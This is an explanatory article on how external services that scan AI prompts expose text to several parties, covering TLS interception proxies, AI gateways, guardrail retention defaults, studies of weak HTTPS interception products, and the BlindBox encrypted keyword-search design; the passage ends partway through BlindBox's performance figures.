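# The privacy cost of monitoring AI traffic through external inspection services

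## Who can read a prompt on its way to an AI model

An external inspection service scans prompts (the text people send to an AI model) or the model's answers, and is run by someone other than the user or the model's provider. Employers buy such services to police what their staff and software send to AI companies. Most scanners must read a text to check it, so a prompt that its author thinks of as between them and the AI company often passes as plaintext (readable text) through the computers of several other parties, who may store it or leak it. The resulting loss of privacy depends a good deal on where the scanner sits.

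Organisations accept the loss of privacy partly because secrets leak out. Cloudflare's *Beyond the ban* (2025) cites a survey in which nearly half of employees admitted entering confidential company information into public AI tools. Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026) reports that monthly AI traffic through its firewalls grew twelvefold in about six months. Both companies sell inspection products, so they benefit from alarming figures, but the worry is reasonable.

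Incoming text can also carry a prompt injection, which manipulates a model into ignoring its own instructions. Microsoft notes that OWASP, a software security group, ranked prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models in 2025. AI providers look for customers who misuse their models. Cloudflare says its scanning helps customers comply with GDPR, the European data protection law, and HIPAA, the US law on health records. A hospital may therefore let a scanner read patient records because it has a duty to keep them confidential. Aptible, a hosting company, logs every prompt and response so that customers can answer compliance questions later.

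### What TLS protects, and from whom

The TLS protocol encrypts a connection between two computers, and HTTPS is web traffic carried over TLS. The connection begins with a handshake, in which the client, such as a laptop, sends a random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports and, usually, its half of a key exchange. The server replies with its half. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, but an eavesdropper who recorded the whole exchange cannot. The server also sends a certificate, which ties a public key to the server's name, and signs the handshake with the matching private key to prove that the certificate is its own. Both sides then split their traffic into records and encrypt each record with the shared keys.

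Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, the current standard, aims to make data sent over a TLS connection "only visible to the endpoints". Even an attacker who controls the entire network between the endpoints should be unable to read the data or alter it undetected. The length of a message remains visible unless the endpoints pad it.

The TLS standard defines an endpoint as the client or server of a connection, which need not be the person who wrote the prompt or the model that will answer it. The computer at the far end of the connection receives the plaintext, and TLS does not govern what happens to it there. For this reason, Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026) treat the AI company as untrusted in *LLM-Redactor*, a comparison of eight ways to hide sensitive text from AI companies. They argue that TLS defeats a passive eavesdropper, but the company may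 log a prompt, retain it, train on it or have to produce it under subpoena.

In the standard, Rescorla also lets the designers of software that runs on top of TLS decide how a client should interpret the certificates it receives. In practice, whoever administers the laptop has a say too.

### One prompt, five encrypted connections

Suppose an employee of an American hospital types this into the hospital's AI assistant, a web application that runs in a commercial data centre: "Helen Marsh, principal of Eastbrook Elementary School, has tested positive for hepatitis C. Draft a letter to her family doctor." The hospital and patient are invented, but the products that could handle the text are real.

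A scanner could check prompts on the laptop itself, before anything leaves. The program that Agyemang and colleagues built does this. It replaces names and passwords with placeholders, sends the altered prompt, and puts the originals back into the answer. No outside party has to read anything for the check to happen. This hospital's scanners check prompts after they leave the laptop.

The first of them is a web proxy that acts as a middlebox, a device or program on the network path that examines or changes traffic between the two ends. When the laptop requests a connection to the assistant, the proxy responds in the assistant's place with a substitute certificate. It then decrypts the request, reads it, and opens a second TLS connection to the real assistant. This is called TLS interception. A browser would normally warn the employee about the substitute certificate. *HTTPS Interception Weakens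 TLS Security*, an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains that no warning appears because administrators install a trusted certificate on each device in advance, which the browser uses to validate whatever the proxy presents. The laptop can then verify only its link to the proxy and has to rely on the proxy to verify the connection to the assistant.

Cloudflare, whose main business is carrying and filtering web traffic, sells a proxy that can read prompts. Cloudflare's *Monitor prompts and responses* says customers can review what staff send to supported AI applications once they enable TLS decryption. Customers choose what the proxy records, and Cloudflare's *Logging options* describes three levels of detail.

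The shallowest setting keeps the words that triggered a rule, in masked form, plus 75 bytes of text on either side. If a rule matched the name Helen Marsh, the log would mask her name but could still show her job, her school and the words "has tested positive for hepatit". A deeper setting keeps the full prompt and the model's answer, along with a conversation ID that lets security staff reconstruct a whole chat. In 2025 it worked only for the public services ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. Cloudflare encrypts both kinds of log so that only the customer can decrypt them. Its systems handle the plaintext during the scan, but its staff cannot read the stored copy, though the hospital's own security staff can. The deepest setting sends a complete, unaltered copy of the request to storage that the customer chooses, possibly at another company, and Cloudflare's encryption protects that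 copy only in transit.

The proxy passes the prompt to the assistant's own server, which needs the plaintext to work. The server then sends the request to an AI gateway rather than directly to the AI provider. An AI gateway is software that an organisation uses to route, log and check its requests to AI models.

A gateway doesn't need to intercept traffic, because the developer has set up the application to send its requests there. A sample request in *Logging*, a guide to Cloudflare's separate gateway product, goes to a Cloudflare address and names an OpenAI model in its text. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for API routers, services that forward requests to AI providers under their own or pooled accounts. The router ends the client's TLS session and opens another to the provider, so it can read the prompt, the response, any passwords in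 the traffic, and whatever an AI agent (a model that operates software tools) exchanges with its tools. An otherwise unmodified application can switch to such a service by changing one address.

An interception proxy inserts itself into a connection addressed to another party, and it needs the administrator's certificate to do so without triggering a warning. A gateway is the connection's intended endpoint, so its certificate is genuine and a test for tampering would find nothing wrong. Both still read everything and prevent the client from seeing what happens beyond them. As Xie and colleagues point out, an agent cannot tell from the outside whether the router passed on the provider's exact answer or a substitute. Consent also differs, though perhaps less than one would expect, because the developer chose the gateway but the employee typing about Helen Marsh may never have heard of it.

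Gateways vary widely in what they keep by default, so two hospitals could buy similar ones and end up with very different archives without anyone having decided on it. Cloudflare's gateway keeps logs by default, and each entry can include the prompt and the response. A developer can mark a request so that the gateway stores only metadata such as its cost and token count (a measure of text length), but this does not change what the customer has arranged to export elsewhere. MintMCP, another gateway vendor, keeps the full response and the full chat history leading up to a request for seven days by default, according to its *Data Retention and Permissions*. Pangolin's gateway keeps no transcripts until an administrator sets a retention period. It then stores the raw text together with the user's identity, if it knows it.

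### The guardrail and the provider

The gateway in this example sends a copy of the text to an outside guardrail, a classifier or set of rules that decides whether to allow a prompt or an output. Bifrost, for example, is a gateway that can use Google Cloud's Model Armor as its guardrail. According to Bifrost's documentation, the gateway chooses when to call Model Armor and sends it the relevant text, Model Armor checks the text against the customer's policy, and the gateway then blocks or rewrites the request based on the result. The model provider takes no part in this exchange, and the employee sees at most a refusal.

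Whether an inspection service keeps a record of prompts also depends on its settings. According to Google Cloud's *Configure logging*, customers using models on Google's own cloud platform can choose whether Model Armor logs its checks. If they turn logging on, the logs contain the prompt and the response. According to Check Point's *AI Guardrails Dashboard*, the company's screening service, formerly Lakera Guard, records all the prompts and model outputs it screens by default. Customers can turn this off and still get a verdict on each request. Check Point (2026) states in its privacy sheet for the service that it keeps the data for the length of the subscription plus three months. It stores the data in its cloud environments, which include Amazon's infrastructure. The company also sells a version that customers run on their own machines, in which case the text generally stays with the customer.

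Check Point masks the personal details it detects before storing a prompt, so "Helen Marsh" would become a tag reading "NAME". The rest of the sentence would probably survive, and because Eastbrook Elementary has only one principal, a reader could still work out who she is. Agyemang and colleagues measured this weakness with different software, a common name-recognition tool combined with pattern rules. They ran it on 200 invented prompts that identified people or organisations indirectly, by role or relationship, and found that 95% of the identifying passages remained at least partly visible in the outgoing text. That figure overstates how often a reader could identify the person or organisation, because the test counted a surviving fragment of four characters as a leak, and only about 11% of the passages came through word for word.

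The model provider is the last party that can read a prompt. OpenAI keeps abuse-detection logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, and longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI sees a need to prevent harm. For requests to its US and European regional addresses, OpenAI uses another company, Cloudflare, to end the TLS connection and decrypt the traffic. A service can check text without keeping it. OpenAI lists its moderation service, which customers can use to screen text for harmful content, as retaining no data.

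Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a different default for developers who use its models through the API. Anthropic does not keep their prompts and outputs, except for a group of models, including Claude Fable 5.2, that require 30-day retention. It may keep text that its safety systems flag for up to two years. It also signs HIPAA agreements with healthcare customers, but these do not cover outside tools and services that the customer has connected to its application. Anthropic's promises about Helen Marsh's diagnosis therefore do not cover the copies in the logs of the proxy, the gateway and the guardrail, and the hospital has to settle terms separately with each company that runs them.

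By this point at least five TLS connections have carried the diagnosis: laptop to proxy, proxy to assistant, assistant to gateway, gateway to guardrail, and gateway to provider. Each may have worked as the TLS standard specifies. Many prompts take a shorter route. If the employee had opened ChatGPT in a browser, the text would have gone through the proxy and then to OpenAI.

### Five questions about any inspection arrangement

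The same five questions apply whether an employer scans traffic on its own equipment or a legislature requires a messaging company to scan messages.

1. Who else can read the text? The count should include every company whose systems hold plaintext even for a moment, and its subcontractors. Some designs try to bring the number down to zero, either with cryptography or with a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator.

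2. What does each party keep, and for how long? A scanner that reads a prompt in memory and discards it creates a much smaller exposure than one that files it for the life of a contract. Defaults deserve attention because many customers will never change them. So do exports, since deleting a prompt at the gateway leaves the copy in outside storage untouched.

3. What new target for attackers appears? The hospital's gateway gathers prompts from every department in one place, along with the keys to its AI accounts. LiteLLM, one such gateway, suffered serious security failures in 2026.

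4. What else could someone use the access for? An employer that installed a proxy to catch leaks can also use it to watch its staff. Stored text is within reach of the courts as well: OpenAI, responding to The New York Times's demands for user data, wrote that it removes business customers' inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days "unless we are legally required to retain them". A party that can block a prompt can usually alter one too.

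5. Does the connection itself become weaker? With interception this is a real danger, because the laptop no longer checks the far server's certificate and depends on a proxy that may check it badly, as some products did. A gateway or a guardrail service can leave the encryption on every link as strong as before. An arrangement can therefore pass this test completely and still expose the whole text to four or five companies.

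## HTTPS interception products that weakened the connections they inspected

Companies were decrypting their employees' web traffic long before any of it went to AI models. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) cites a March 2015 count of nearly 60 manufacturers advertising products for this purpose. Buyers wanted to catch malware and leaks of company data. But an interception product also takes over the browser's job of checking that a website is genuine and requiring strong encryption. Researchers who tested these products over the following years found that many did this job badly and a few did not do it at all.

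### How a proxy can pass for any website

Every computer holds a list of root certificates, which belong to organisations called certificate authorities. An authority checks that an applicant controls a domain name and then signs a certificate for it. To decide whether to trust a website, a browser follows the chain of signatures from the site's certificate back to a root on the list, and it warns the user if it cannot reach one.

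A hospital's proxy acts as its own certificate authority, because no reputable authority would give it a certificate for an AI company's website. Administrators install the proxy's root certificate as trusted on each laptop, and the matching private key stays on the proxy. When an employee opens a website, the proxy uses that key to sign a substitute certificate, which the browser accepts because it traces back to a root on its trusted list.

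On its second connection, to the real website, the proxy chooses the protocol version and the cipher (the encryption method), and it should check the website's certificate. The laptop cannot detect a failure in any of these steps. If the proxy accepts a forged certificate from an impostor, it will still present a valid one to the browser. Websites could once use key pinning to restrict which keys a browser would accept for them, but this did not help against a faulty proxy. Durumeric and colleagues point out that Chrome, Firefox and Safari skipped the pinning check whenever a certificate led back to a root that an administrator had installed.

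The root certificate is itself a risk, because the laptop will trust anyone who holds the matching private key. *Monsters in the Middleboxes*, a 2019 article by Fisher and Valenta for Cloudflare, gives the example of wireless headphones from Sennheiser. Users had to install a root certificate with insecure settings, which could have let any attacker impersonate websites to them. The risk can remain after the proxy is removed. *On the Evaluation of X.509 Certificate Processing in Transport Layer Security Interceptors* (Berbecaru, Sisinni and Simone, 2024) warns that the root stays on the laptop after the product's licence runs out, and that such roots may be valid for around ten years.

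### How web servers detected the proxies

Durumeric's group, which included researchers from Mozilla, Google and Cloudflare, worked out how a web server could detect interception without access to the user's computer. Each web request includes a User-Agent header, which gives the browser's name and version. The TLS handshake that precedes the request also helps identify the browser, because each browser family offers its own list of ciphers and optional features in its own order. A proxy usually passes the header along unchanged but conducts the handshake with different TLS software. The server can therefore detect the proxy when the header names Firefox but the handshake is one that Firefox could not have produced.

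One sign of interception was an optional TLS feature called Heartbeat, which none of the four main browsers had ever supported. The researchers found that 82% of the connections they counted as intercepted offered it. They also recorded the handshakes of 104 products, including corporate proxies, antivirus programs and malware. Almost every product had a unique handshake, so the researchers could often identify which one had intercepted a connection.

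The method misses a proxy that copies the browser's own list. It also wrongly flags automated programs that pass themselves off as Chrome, since their headers and handshakes don't match either.

The researchers applied the test to 7.75 billion handshakes at three places, chosen so that the quirks of one would not decide the result:

- **Firefox's update servers.** Only Firefox contacts these, so there were few impostors to confuse the count. But some antivirus products left Firefox alone while intercepting other browsers, and Firefox keeps its own list of roots, which gives administrators an extra installation step. The rate was 4.0%.
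- **A set of popular e-commerce sites.** An invisible image on the pages recorded the handshakes of visitors using any browser. The rate was 6.2%, after the researchers threw out handshakes that looked like the work of automated programs.
- **Cloudflare's network.** The first count was 31%, which the researchers blamed largely on bots with false headers. They then kept only large American networks that mainly serve homes, offices and phones, and the rate fell to 10.9%. They still advised caution about the exact number.

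From all three, they estimated that products intercepted 5–10% of HTTPS connections. Two earlier studies, which examined the certificates received on the user's side, had found rates of 0.2% and 0.4%.

Employers accounted for only part of this interception. Of the intercepted e-commerce connections that the researchers could trace to a product, antivirus software on the user's own computer intercepted 58% and corporate proxies 35%. Nearly half of the intercepted Firefox connections came from Android phones, mostly on mobile carriers' networks, and the researchers could not tell which app was responsible. The overall interception rate is therefore a poor estimate of how many employers read their staff's traffic.

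### What interception did to the encryption

Durumeric and colleagues graded the security of connections from A to F. An A meant encryption as good as a modern browser's, a B meant imperfect settings with no known attack, and a C meant that a known attack would work. An F meant that an attacker between the proxy and the website could intercept and decrypt the session, for instance because the product did not check certificates or offered ciphers that cryptographers had broken long before. To measure the damage, they compared the grade of the browser named in each intercepted connection's header with the grade of the handshake that arrived.

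| Connections measured | Intercepted, as a share of all | Less secure, as a share of intercepted | Graded F, as a share of intercepted | More secure, as a share of intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers, February 2016 | 4.0% | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce sites, August–September 2015 | 6.2% | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Cloudflare, selected US networks, May 2016 | 10.9% | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |
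| E-commerce sites, network middleboxes only | – | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |

The last three columns cover only intercepted connections. Interception had weakened between about 1.6% and 4.9% of all connections at the three places, calculated by multiplying each place's interception rate by the share of intercepted connections that became less secure. The paper's introduction puts that share at 97% for Firefox, 32% for e-commerce and 54% for Cloudflare. Its results table gives lower figures, which are probably right because the later text and the conference slides agree with them.

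The bottom row matters most for an employer that buys a proxy. It covers e-commerce connections in which the middlebox had added a line to the request that revealed its presence, and well over half of them earned an F. The researchers also picked out 25 networks with heavy interception by a single product, most of which belonged to banks and other financial firms, government agencies, and schools or universities. Interception had made security worse in 24 of the 25.

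Some connections did improve, because a proxy with reasonably current software can protect a browser that is years out of date. The size of that benefit depended on when the researchers graded the connections, since security standards changed during the study. They considered RC4, an old cipher, acceptable in the 2015 data but graded it a C in the 2016 data, which lowered the grades of older browsers and made some proxies look better by comparison.

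An F also indicates exposure to attack, not an actual break-in. An attacker would still need a position on the network between the proxy and the website, and the study did not cover whether such attacks were happening.

### Whether good configuration could have avoided the loss

Vendors could fairly reply that interception doesn't require bad encryption. Durumeric and colleagues acknowledge in their conference slides that a product performing high-quality handshakes creates no inherent security risk. In early 2016, they ran laboratory tests on twelve corporate middleboxes with default settings. One, from Blue Coat, earned an A because it offered websites the same ciphers as the browser. The other eleven weakened the connection, and five of them earned an F. Of twenty antivirus and parental-control products, two also matched the browser and ten earned an F.

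The grades covered only the TLS handshake, and browsers had added other protections. Chrome and Firefox, for instance, came with their own lists of revoked certificates. No product in the study had these additional checks, so even an A-grade proxy probably left its users somewhat worse off than a current browser would have.

Administrators had difficulty improving on the default settings. The researchers described many middleboxes as convoluted and crash-prone to install, and sometimes the same steps gave different results. Cisco's product let administrators choose which ciphers to permit, but only through a blank text box, with no list of ciphers and no documentation. The researchers suspected that this sort of design explained much of the poor security they had measured on real networks.

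The researchers reported the flaws to manufacturers in August 2016. Several had already issued fixes or promised to, and many never replied. One company refused to accept the report without a product serial number. Several said that secure configuration was the customer's responsibility and that they would not change their defaults. That reply is weak because their settings were so hard to use. The defence holds for interception as a technique, but most customers did not have well-configured products.

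### Later tests of interception products

Vendors had a year or more to improve before the next large test. Waked, Mannan and Youssef (2018), in *The Sorry State of TLS Security in Enterprise Interception Appliances*, examined 13 network products between July 2017 and March 2018, again on factory settings. They built a website that presented faulty certificates and observed how each product handled them. Four products checked no certificates by default. Eleven accepted certificates signed with MD5, an algorithm long considered unsafe.

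Three products shipped with the same private key in every copy. Anyone who obtained one copy could therefore impersonate websites to other customers who had kept the default key. The manual for one of these products falsely stated that the installer generated a fresh key.

The products also hid weaknesses from their users. Ten of the 13 used TLS 1.2, then the current version, for the connection to the laptop even when the connection to the website had fallen back to an older version, so a careful user who inspected the connection would have seen nothing wrong.

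Comodo's firewall had a setting, on by default, that made it accept every certificate. When Waked and colleagues switched the setting off, the firewall still accepted faulty certificates.

Some products had improved since Durumeric's tests. Microsoft's gateway had checked no certificates in 2016 but now did. Cisco's no longer offered the worst ciphers, though its latest release accepted some expired certificates that the previous one had blocked. The researchers contacted six companies after their first round of tests, and three replied, one with an automatic message. Netgate, which sells the firewall pfSense, said it opposed TLS interception on philosophical grounds but included it because customers kept asking for it.

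The most recent of these tests was narrower but had better results. In 2022 Berbecaru and colleagues ran 49 certificate tests against two web proxies, Mitmproxy and Squid, and two antivirus products, Kaspersky and ESET. All four rejected or flagged certificates that no trusted authority had signed. This is the most basic check, and several older products had failed it. Only ESET blocked certificates that an authority had revoked, for example because someone had stolen the key, and it let them through when the researchers changed the web server software. Many ordinary TLS programs also skip the revocation check, so this failure is not unusual.

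Four products are a small sample, and none was a corporate appliance of the kind a hospital would buy. Squid is still informative, because Waked and colleagues found that most of the appliances they examined used it for interception. Commercial laboratories also test appliances, and NSS Labs' *When Firewalls Fail Gracefully* describes a 2025 round of corporate firewall tests that included TLS handling. Palo Alto Networks and Fortinet confirmed patches within days for the problems those tests exposed, a much quicker response than researchers got in 2016 or 2018, though these were not necessarily TLS problems.

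### Official warnings and advice

The US government took up the subject in March 2017, a few weeks after Durumeric's group presented its study. Will Dormann, an analyst at the software-flaw research centre CERT/CC, had raised it in a blog post two years earlier. He told SecurityWeek that the post was based on a very small sample of products and was meant to prompt further investigation.

US-CERT, a government team that later became part of CISA, followed with an alert that cites the 2017 study and adds that products rarely passed certificate errors on to the user. The alert advises organisations to weigh the pros and cons of interception and, if they go ahead, to confirm that the product checks certificates properly and passes on any warnings. It recommends testing with badssl.com, a public site that presents faulty certificates on purpose. If a certificate test there blocks a laptop connected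 directly to the internet, it should also block the same laptop behind the interception product.

When CERT/CC tried the recommended comparison on a firewall from Untangle, it found that the product did not inspect traffic to badssl.com by default. The browser would then receive the faulty certificates directly and block them, so the firewall would appear to pass the test even though it had not checked them. CERT/CC had to change the settings before it could test the firewall.

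In *Man-in-the-Middle Attacks and "HTTPS Inspection Products"* (2017), the US health department told organisations covered by HIPAA to include interception products in their risk analysis for electronic patient records. The invented hospital with the hepatitis C prompt would therefore have to consider that its proxy could expose Helen Marsh's diagnosis as well as protect it.

The National Security Agency (NSA) published an advisory on the risks of TLS inspection and ways to reduce them in November 2019, and lists a later version dated 16 December 2019. CISA's *NSA Releases Cyber Advisory* (2019) encouraged administrators to read it and referred them back to the 2017 alert. *The NSA HSTS Security Feature Mystery*, by the interception tool maker Netresec, describes reading the advisory as a definitive guide and getting stuck on a paragraph about HSTS, a setting that makes browsers use only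 HTTPS for a given site.

### What TLS 1.3 changed

TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed RC4 and the other broken ciphers behind many of the bad grades, so a proxy that connects to a website over TLS 1.3 cannot use them on that connection. A proxy whose root certificate is on the laptop can still intercept TLS 1.3 traffic, and the new version cannot force the proxy to check the website's certificate.

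TLS 1.3 did more to disrupt passive monitoring. Under older versions, a company could give a monitoring device a copy of its own server's private key. If the connection used a particular form of key exchange, the device could then decrypt recorded traffic without taking part in the connection. TLS 1.3 removed that form, and connections now normally use temporary keys that can't be derived from the server's private key.

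NIST's *Addressing Visibility Challenges with TLS 1.3 within the Enterprise*, which the US standards agency completed in September 2025, gives companies practical ways to regain visibility into traffic encrypted with TLS 1.3. It covers traffic inside a company's own data centres and cloud systems, so it offers little help with inspecting prompts sent to an outside AI company. Some engineers disliked the project. Responding to a draft on the mailing list of the group that maintains TLS, Preuß Mattsson argued that any monitoring should happen inside the endpoints, require authentication, and access as little data as possible.

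Nick Sullivan, a co-author of the 2017 study who led Cloudflare's cryptography team at the time, told TechTarget that intercepting proxies were also slowing the adoption of TLS 1.3, then the new version of the protocol. Laptops behind an old proxy may use an old version of TLS even when both the browser and the website support the new one.

### Missing measurements of AI traffic

The 2017 figures describe browsers and products from a decade ago, and there are few newer ones. Fisher and Valenta repeated the count on Cloudflare's traffic over two days in March 2019. They found interception in 18.6% of requests from browsers they could recognise, and in 11.3% of all requests. They took the second figure to mean that the rate had changed little from the earlier 10.9%. The comparison is loose, because the 10.9% came from selected American networks and the new sample from Cloudflare's traffic as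 a whole. Cloudflare has since retired the detection software, *MITMEngine*, whose page marks it as archived in May 2024.

None of these measurements covers AI traffic. The 2019 count predates ChatGPT by more than three years, and the product tests used ordinary websites. They cannot show how many prompts pass through interception proxies today, or how well those proxies protect the link to the AI company. Repeating the 2017 method would give only a partial answer, because it relies on a mismatch between a well-known browser and the proxy's TLS software, and many prompts come from programs that call a model directly. Those programs often use the same general-purpose TLS software that proxies are built on, so a server would probably have much less evidence of interception.

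### Proposals for safer interception

Engineers have suggested ways to give the laptop back some of its control. One proposal would have the proxy identify itself and send the browser details of its connection to the real website, so that the browser could check them. Another, called mcTLS, would let the two ends of a connection name the middleboxes they permit and decide which data each may access. Durumeric and colleagues report that standards groups were very hostile to such ideas, and that security specialists had not agreed on whether interception was acceptable at all.

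Either proposal could repair the checks that interception breaks, but a middlebox would still have to read a prompt to search it for patient names. BlindBox, another system that the 2017 paper discusses, was designed to search for forbidden strings while the traffic stayed encrypted.

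## BlindBox and the search for forbidden strings in encrypted traffic

A middlebox that stops patient names from leaving a hospital only has to compare outgoing traffic with a list of names. Searchable encryption makes this possible without decrypting the traffic, because it lets someone test whether encrypted text contains a given string. In *BlindBox*, Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015) applied this idea to deep packet inspection, which examines the contents of network traffic as well as the addresses on it. They wanted to replace TLS interception, whose products often weakened the connections they inspected.

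### Four parties and two secrets

BlindBox involves four parties. The sender and the receiver are the two ends of a connection, such as a laptop and a web server, and the middlebox sits between them. The rule generator, typically a security company such as McAfee, writes the list of suspicious strings and signs each rule so that others can check where it came from. It takes no part after delivering the rules.

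In BlindBox, the middlebox's operator may know the list of forbidden strings but should not be able to read the traffic, and the two endpoints should not learn what is on the list. Security companies earn money from their lists, and an attacker who had seen one could avoid the strings on it. Hiding the list from the endpoints makes BlindBox much more complicated, because otherwise they could encrypt the list themselves and give it to the middlebox.

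### How the sender encrypts the text

The connection starts with an ordinary TLS handshake, from which both endpoints derive three keys. One encrypts the traffic as usual, another, *k*, is for the searchable copy, and the last ensures that both endpoints generate the same random numbers. The sender then transmits everything twice, once over TLS for the receiver to read and once as a stream of encrypted tokens for the middlebox to search.

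The sender makes the tokens by sliding an eight-byte window along the text, one byte at a time. In plain English text a byte is one letter, space or punctuation mark, so "Helen Marsh" produces "Helen Ma", "elen Mar", "len Mars" and "en Marsh". Because the tokens overlap, any forbidden string of eight bytes appears as a complete token wherever it starts. The middlebox splits longer strings into eight-byte pieces and looks for all of them.

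The sender encrypts each token as

$$\text{salt},\quad \mathrm{AES}_{\mathrm{AES}_k(t)}(\text{salt}) \bmod RS$$

Here *t* is the token and *k* is the key that the two endpoints share. AES is a standard cipher, and AES*ₖ*(*t*) is *t* encrypted with *k*. The salt is a number that changes each time the same token appears. *RS* is 2⁴⁰, and "mod *RS*" takes the remainder after dividing by *RS*, which shortens the result to five bytes.

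The sender uses AES to encrypt each eight-letter token, then uses AES again, with the result as the key, to encrypt the salt, so that repeats of the same token look different. Without the second step, the same token would always produce the same code, and the operator could guess common words by counting repeats.

Suppose the middlebox holds AES*ₖ*(*r*), the encrypted form of a rule *r*, but not *k* itself. It can use AES*ₖ*(*r*) as a key to encrypt the salt, shorten the result to five bytes and compare it with what the sender transmitted. The two values agree if the rule and the token are the same string, and otherwise have only about a one in a trillion chance of agreeing.

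BlindBox avoids the slow process of testing every token against every rule. The sender announces one starting salt and, for each token, adds to it the number of times that token has already appeared. The middlebox keeps the same count for each rule, so it can calculate in advance what each forbidden string will look like the next time it appears. It stores those values in a sorted tree and looks up each incoming token once. With 3,000 rules, a lookup took 137 nanoseconds. An older searchable scheme, which has to try every rule, took 5.6 milliseconds, about 40,000 times as long.

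The receiver decrypts the TLS copy, makes its own tokens from it and checks that they match the ones the sender supplied. Without this check, a dishonest sender could put forbidden text in the TLS copy and send harmless tokens alongside it.

### How the middlebox obtains encrypted rules

The middlebox needs AES*ₖ*(*r*) for each rule *r*, but no single party can compute it. The middlebox has the rules but must not be given the key *k*, which the endpoints hold, and the endpoints must not be given the rules.

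Sherry and colleagues bridge this gap with a garbled circuit, a cryptographic technique from the 1980s. An endpoint turns the calculation "encrypt this input with *k*" into a scrambled program that has *k* built in. Anyone can run the program on one input and get the right answer, but nobody can extract the key from it. The steps are:

1. The middlebox tells both endpoints how many keywords it has.
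2. For each keyword, both endpoints build a garbled circuit and send it to the middlebox. They use the same random numbers, so two honest endpoints will build identical circuits.
3. The middlebox compares the two circuits and continues only if they are the same. BlindBox assumes that at least one endpoint is honest, so a matching pair must be correct.
4. The circuit accepts only coded input, with one code for a 0 and another for a 1 at each position. The middlebox collects the codes for its keyword through oblivious transfer, a procedure in which it receives one of two codes and the endpoint cannot tell which.
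5. The middlebox runs the circuit. The circuit checks the rule generator's signature and, if it is valid, returns the encrypted keyword.

The signature check is meant to stop the operator from adding its own search terms. In *Towards Efficient Privacy-Preserving Deep Packet Inspection*, Wang, Lee and colleagues consider this part of the design underdeveloped and warn that a dishonest middlebox could swap in other keywords. Sherry and colleagues assumed that the middlebox would run the detection honestly but try to read whatever it could.

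A garbled circuit is safe to use only once, so the endpoints have to build a new one for every keyword each time they open a connection. This accounts for most of BlindBox's overhead.

### One sentence and one rule

Suppose the only rule is the word "hepatitis", and a nurse types "She has hepatitis C". The rule is nine letters long, so the middlebox looks for two pieces, "hepatiti" and "epatitis". The sentence has 19 characters, including spaces, from which the sender makes 12 tokens. Half of them are enough to show what happens:

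| Token number | Text inside the token | Result at the middlebox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "She has " | No match |
| 8 | " hepatit" | No match |
| 9 | "hepatiti" | Match |
| 10 | "epatitis" | Match |
| 11 | "patitis " | No match |
| 12 | "atitis C" | No match |

The operator learns that the word "hepatitis" begins at the ninth character, and learns the length of the sentence from the number of tokens. The other ten tokens look like random numbers, so the operator cannot read "She has" or the final "C".

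Now suppose the nurse types "She has hep C". The sender makes six tokens, and none match. The operator learns only the length of the message, although the message discloses the same diagnosis.

If a rule searches for "hepatitis" and the message contains "Hepatitis", only "epatitis" matches. The rule does not apply, but the operator still learns that those eight letters are there. Sherry and colleagues acknowledge the same leak for rules that combine several keywords, where the operator sees each match even if the full rule fails. In their tests, nearly all such partial matches were on generic strings like "onmouseover", which is common in web-page code. Partial matches could reveal more in a hospital, where a rule that requires both a patient's name and a diagnosis would show the operator every match on the name, even in messages without the diagnosis.

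### When a match unlocks the whole text

Many of the rules that security companies sell need more than a fixed string. Some look for several strings at particular positions, and others use regular expressions, which describe patterns such as "any nine digits in a row". Sherry and colleagues counted how many rules from existing lists BlindBox could handle in each of its three modes.

| Rule list | One string per rule | Several strings, with positions | A match unlocks the text |
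|---|---|---|---|
| Document watermarks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parental filtering | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Snort Community | 3% | 67% | 100% |
| Snort Emerging Threats | 1.6% | 42% | 100% |
| McAfee Stonesoft | 5% | 40% | 100% |
| Lastline | 0% | 29.1% | 100% |

The last four lists are for detecting intrusions, and BlindBox can apply all of their rules only in the unlocking mode. In this mode, the sender attaches a second code to every token, made by combining the connection's TLS key with a value that depends on the token. Only a middlebox with a rule that matches the token can compute that value and remove it to recover the TLS key. It then decrypts the traffic and passes it to a conventional scanner.

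Sherry and colleagues call this "probable cause privacy", after the American legal standard for a police search. The comparison is generous, since no judge reviews the grounds and a single match with a list the user has never seen is enough. In the nurse's case, the word "hepatitis" would expose everything else the connection carried under that key, including the patient's name if she had typed it. BlindBox works best over long-lived connections, so that could be a lot of text. Sherry and colleagues expected few connections to match, because rule writers try to choose distinctive keywords, but they did not test this mode's performance directly. Users can refuse this mode and allow only exact matching, but the operator then loses between a third and 71% of the intrusion rules in the table.

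### Whom the users still have to trust

BlindBox assumes that at least one endpoint is honest. Two dishonest endpoints could encrypt their messages with a key only they share before sending them, and no scanner of this kind would find anything. The assumption is reasonable for accidental leaks, such as an employee attaching the wrong file, but an employee who controls the laptop and is determined to leak data has other ways to do it.

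The more important assumption is that nobody controls both the middlebox and the rule generator. Sherry and colleagues give the example of a political dissident whose government can coerce both. The government could sign rules for any sensitive term and search the dissident's traffic for it, so they advise against using BlindBox in that situation. Coercing only one of the two would give the government no extra information.

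Wang and colleagues consider the resulting leak fairly small, because a colluding pair would need a list of every possible token to reconstruct the whole text. There are 2⁶⁴ possible eight-byte strings, and a typical list has about 3,000 entries. But surveillance seldom requires the whole text. Three thousand well-chosen names would be enough to find out which employees are writing about a union or a lawsuit. The employees could not check for this, because the rules are hidden from the endpoints.

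In a workplace, the separation might also be weak from the start. The hospital would probably run the middlebox itself and pay the rule generator, so its staff would have to rely on the rule generator to refuse an improper request from its own customer.

### Speed, set-up time and extra traffic

Detection was the fast part of BlindBox. One processor core at the middlebox could inspect up to 186 megabits per second. On synthetic traffic it inspected 166 megabits per second, about twice the 85 that Snort, a widely used open-source scanner, achieved on the same traffic unencrypted. BlindBox had an advantage because it did only exact matching and used faster software to capture packets. Sherry and colleagues described it only as competitive with systems in use, not as faster than Snort.

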